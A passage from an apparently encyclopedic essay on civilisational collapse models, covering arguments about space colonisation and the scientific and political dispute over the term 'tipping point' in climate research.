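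The models give little support to urgent action. Ćirković and Vukotić conclude that technological development and space colonisation should be humanity's top priorities, partly because a species confined to the Earth has almost no chance of surviving for millions of years. But a danger on that timescale does not show that colonisation should come first this century. Starting early also matters far less than surviving long enough to start. If a civilisation could eventually fill a sphere with a radius of a billion light years at nearly the speed of light, starting a million years late would reduce its final volume by only about 0.3 per cent.

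### The dispute over "tipping points"

A comparison with phase transitions can influence public debate even if nobody uses its mathematics. The best evidence comes from climate science, where "tipping point" has become a common term for dangerous change. Social scientists first used the term for American neighbourhoods whose white residents moved away once enough black families had arrived. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* (2000) popularised it, and climate scientists such as James Hansen and Tim Lenton adopted it a few years later. Kopp and colleagues have counted more than 2,200 peer-reviewed papers on climate tipping points.

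Kopp and colleagues object that the term "tipping point" combines abruptness, irreversibility and self-amplification, which often occur separately, and suggests a precision that the science lacks. One review put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic currents anywhere between 1.4 and 8 °C of warming. Many people also mistake the political target of 1.5 °C for a physical threshold. If they expect catastrophe at that point and see none, they may stop trusting scientists, while those who believe the world has already passed it may give up. In a 2023 article, the political scientist Manjana Milkoreit also warned against finding "social tipping points everywhere".

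Milkoreit did not reject the concept, and she worked on *The Global Tipping Points Report 2023*, which Lenton led. Defenders of the concept argue that forecasts of steady change hide the worst risks. A government that expects each tenth of a degree to do about as much harm as the last will prepare badly for the loss of an ice sheet. They also point to beneficial thresholds, such as the point at which electric cars become cheaper than petrol cars and growing sales reduce costs further. *Tipping into Confusion*, a short comment on the dispute, describes the term as shorthand for complex changes in which the feedbacks themselves change. Kopp told Grist, an environmental magazine, that the emphasis on tipping points might have made sense twenty years ago, when the effects of climate change were less obvious.

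The evidence that the term "tipping point" does harm is limited. Kopp and colleagues present several of their claims about fear and fatalism as hypotheses for others to test. In one experiment they cite, participants who read about tipping points and those who read about steady climate change did not differ significantly in how far they thought people could control climate change. That result gives little support to either the hope that talk of tipping points spurs people to act or the fear that it makes them despair.

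The objection to vagueness is stronger, and it applies even more to civilisation than to the climate. Climate scientists can measure temperature and model ice, but Ahmed's "planetary phase shift" has no comparable measure. Zhang and colleagues add that a widely trusted forecast of disaster could help cause one if people responded by grabbing resources or giving up. They recommend conditional forecasts of what will happen if nobody acts, and several scenarios presented side by side.

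Kopp and colleagues also suggest that tipping points are useful in governance only if someone can specify what each organisation would do if it knew a threshold was near and would not do otherwise. Much of the advice drawn from premise 5 fails this test. Seed banks, grain reserves and spare copies of important records would be as useful in a slow decline as in a sudden one, so the case for them does not depend on a phase transition. Postponing an irreversible step might pass, but only if someone could tell how close the threshold was.
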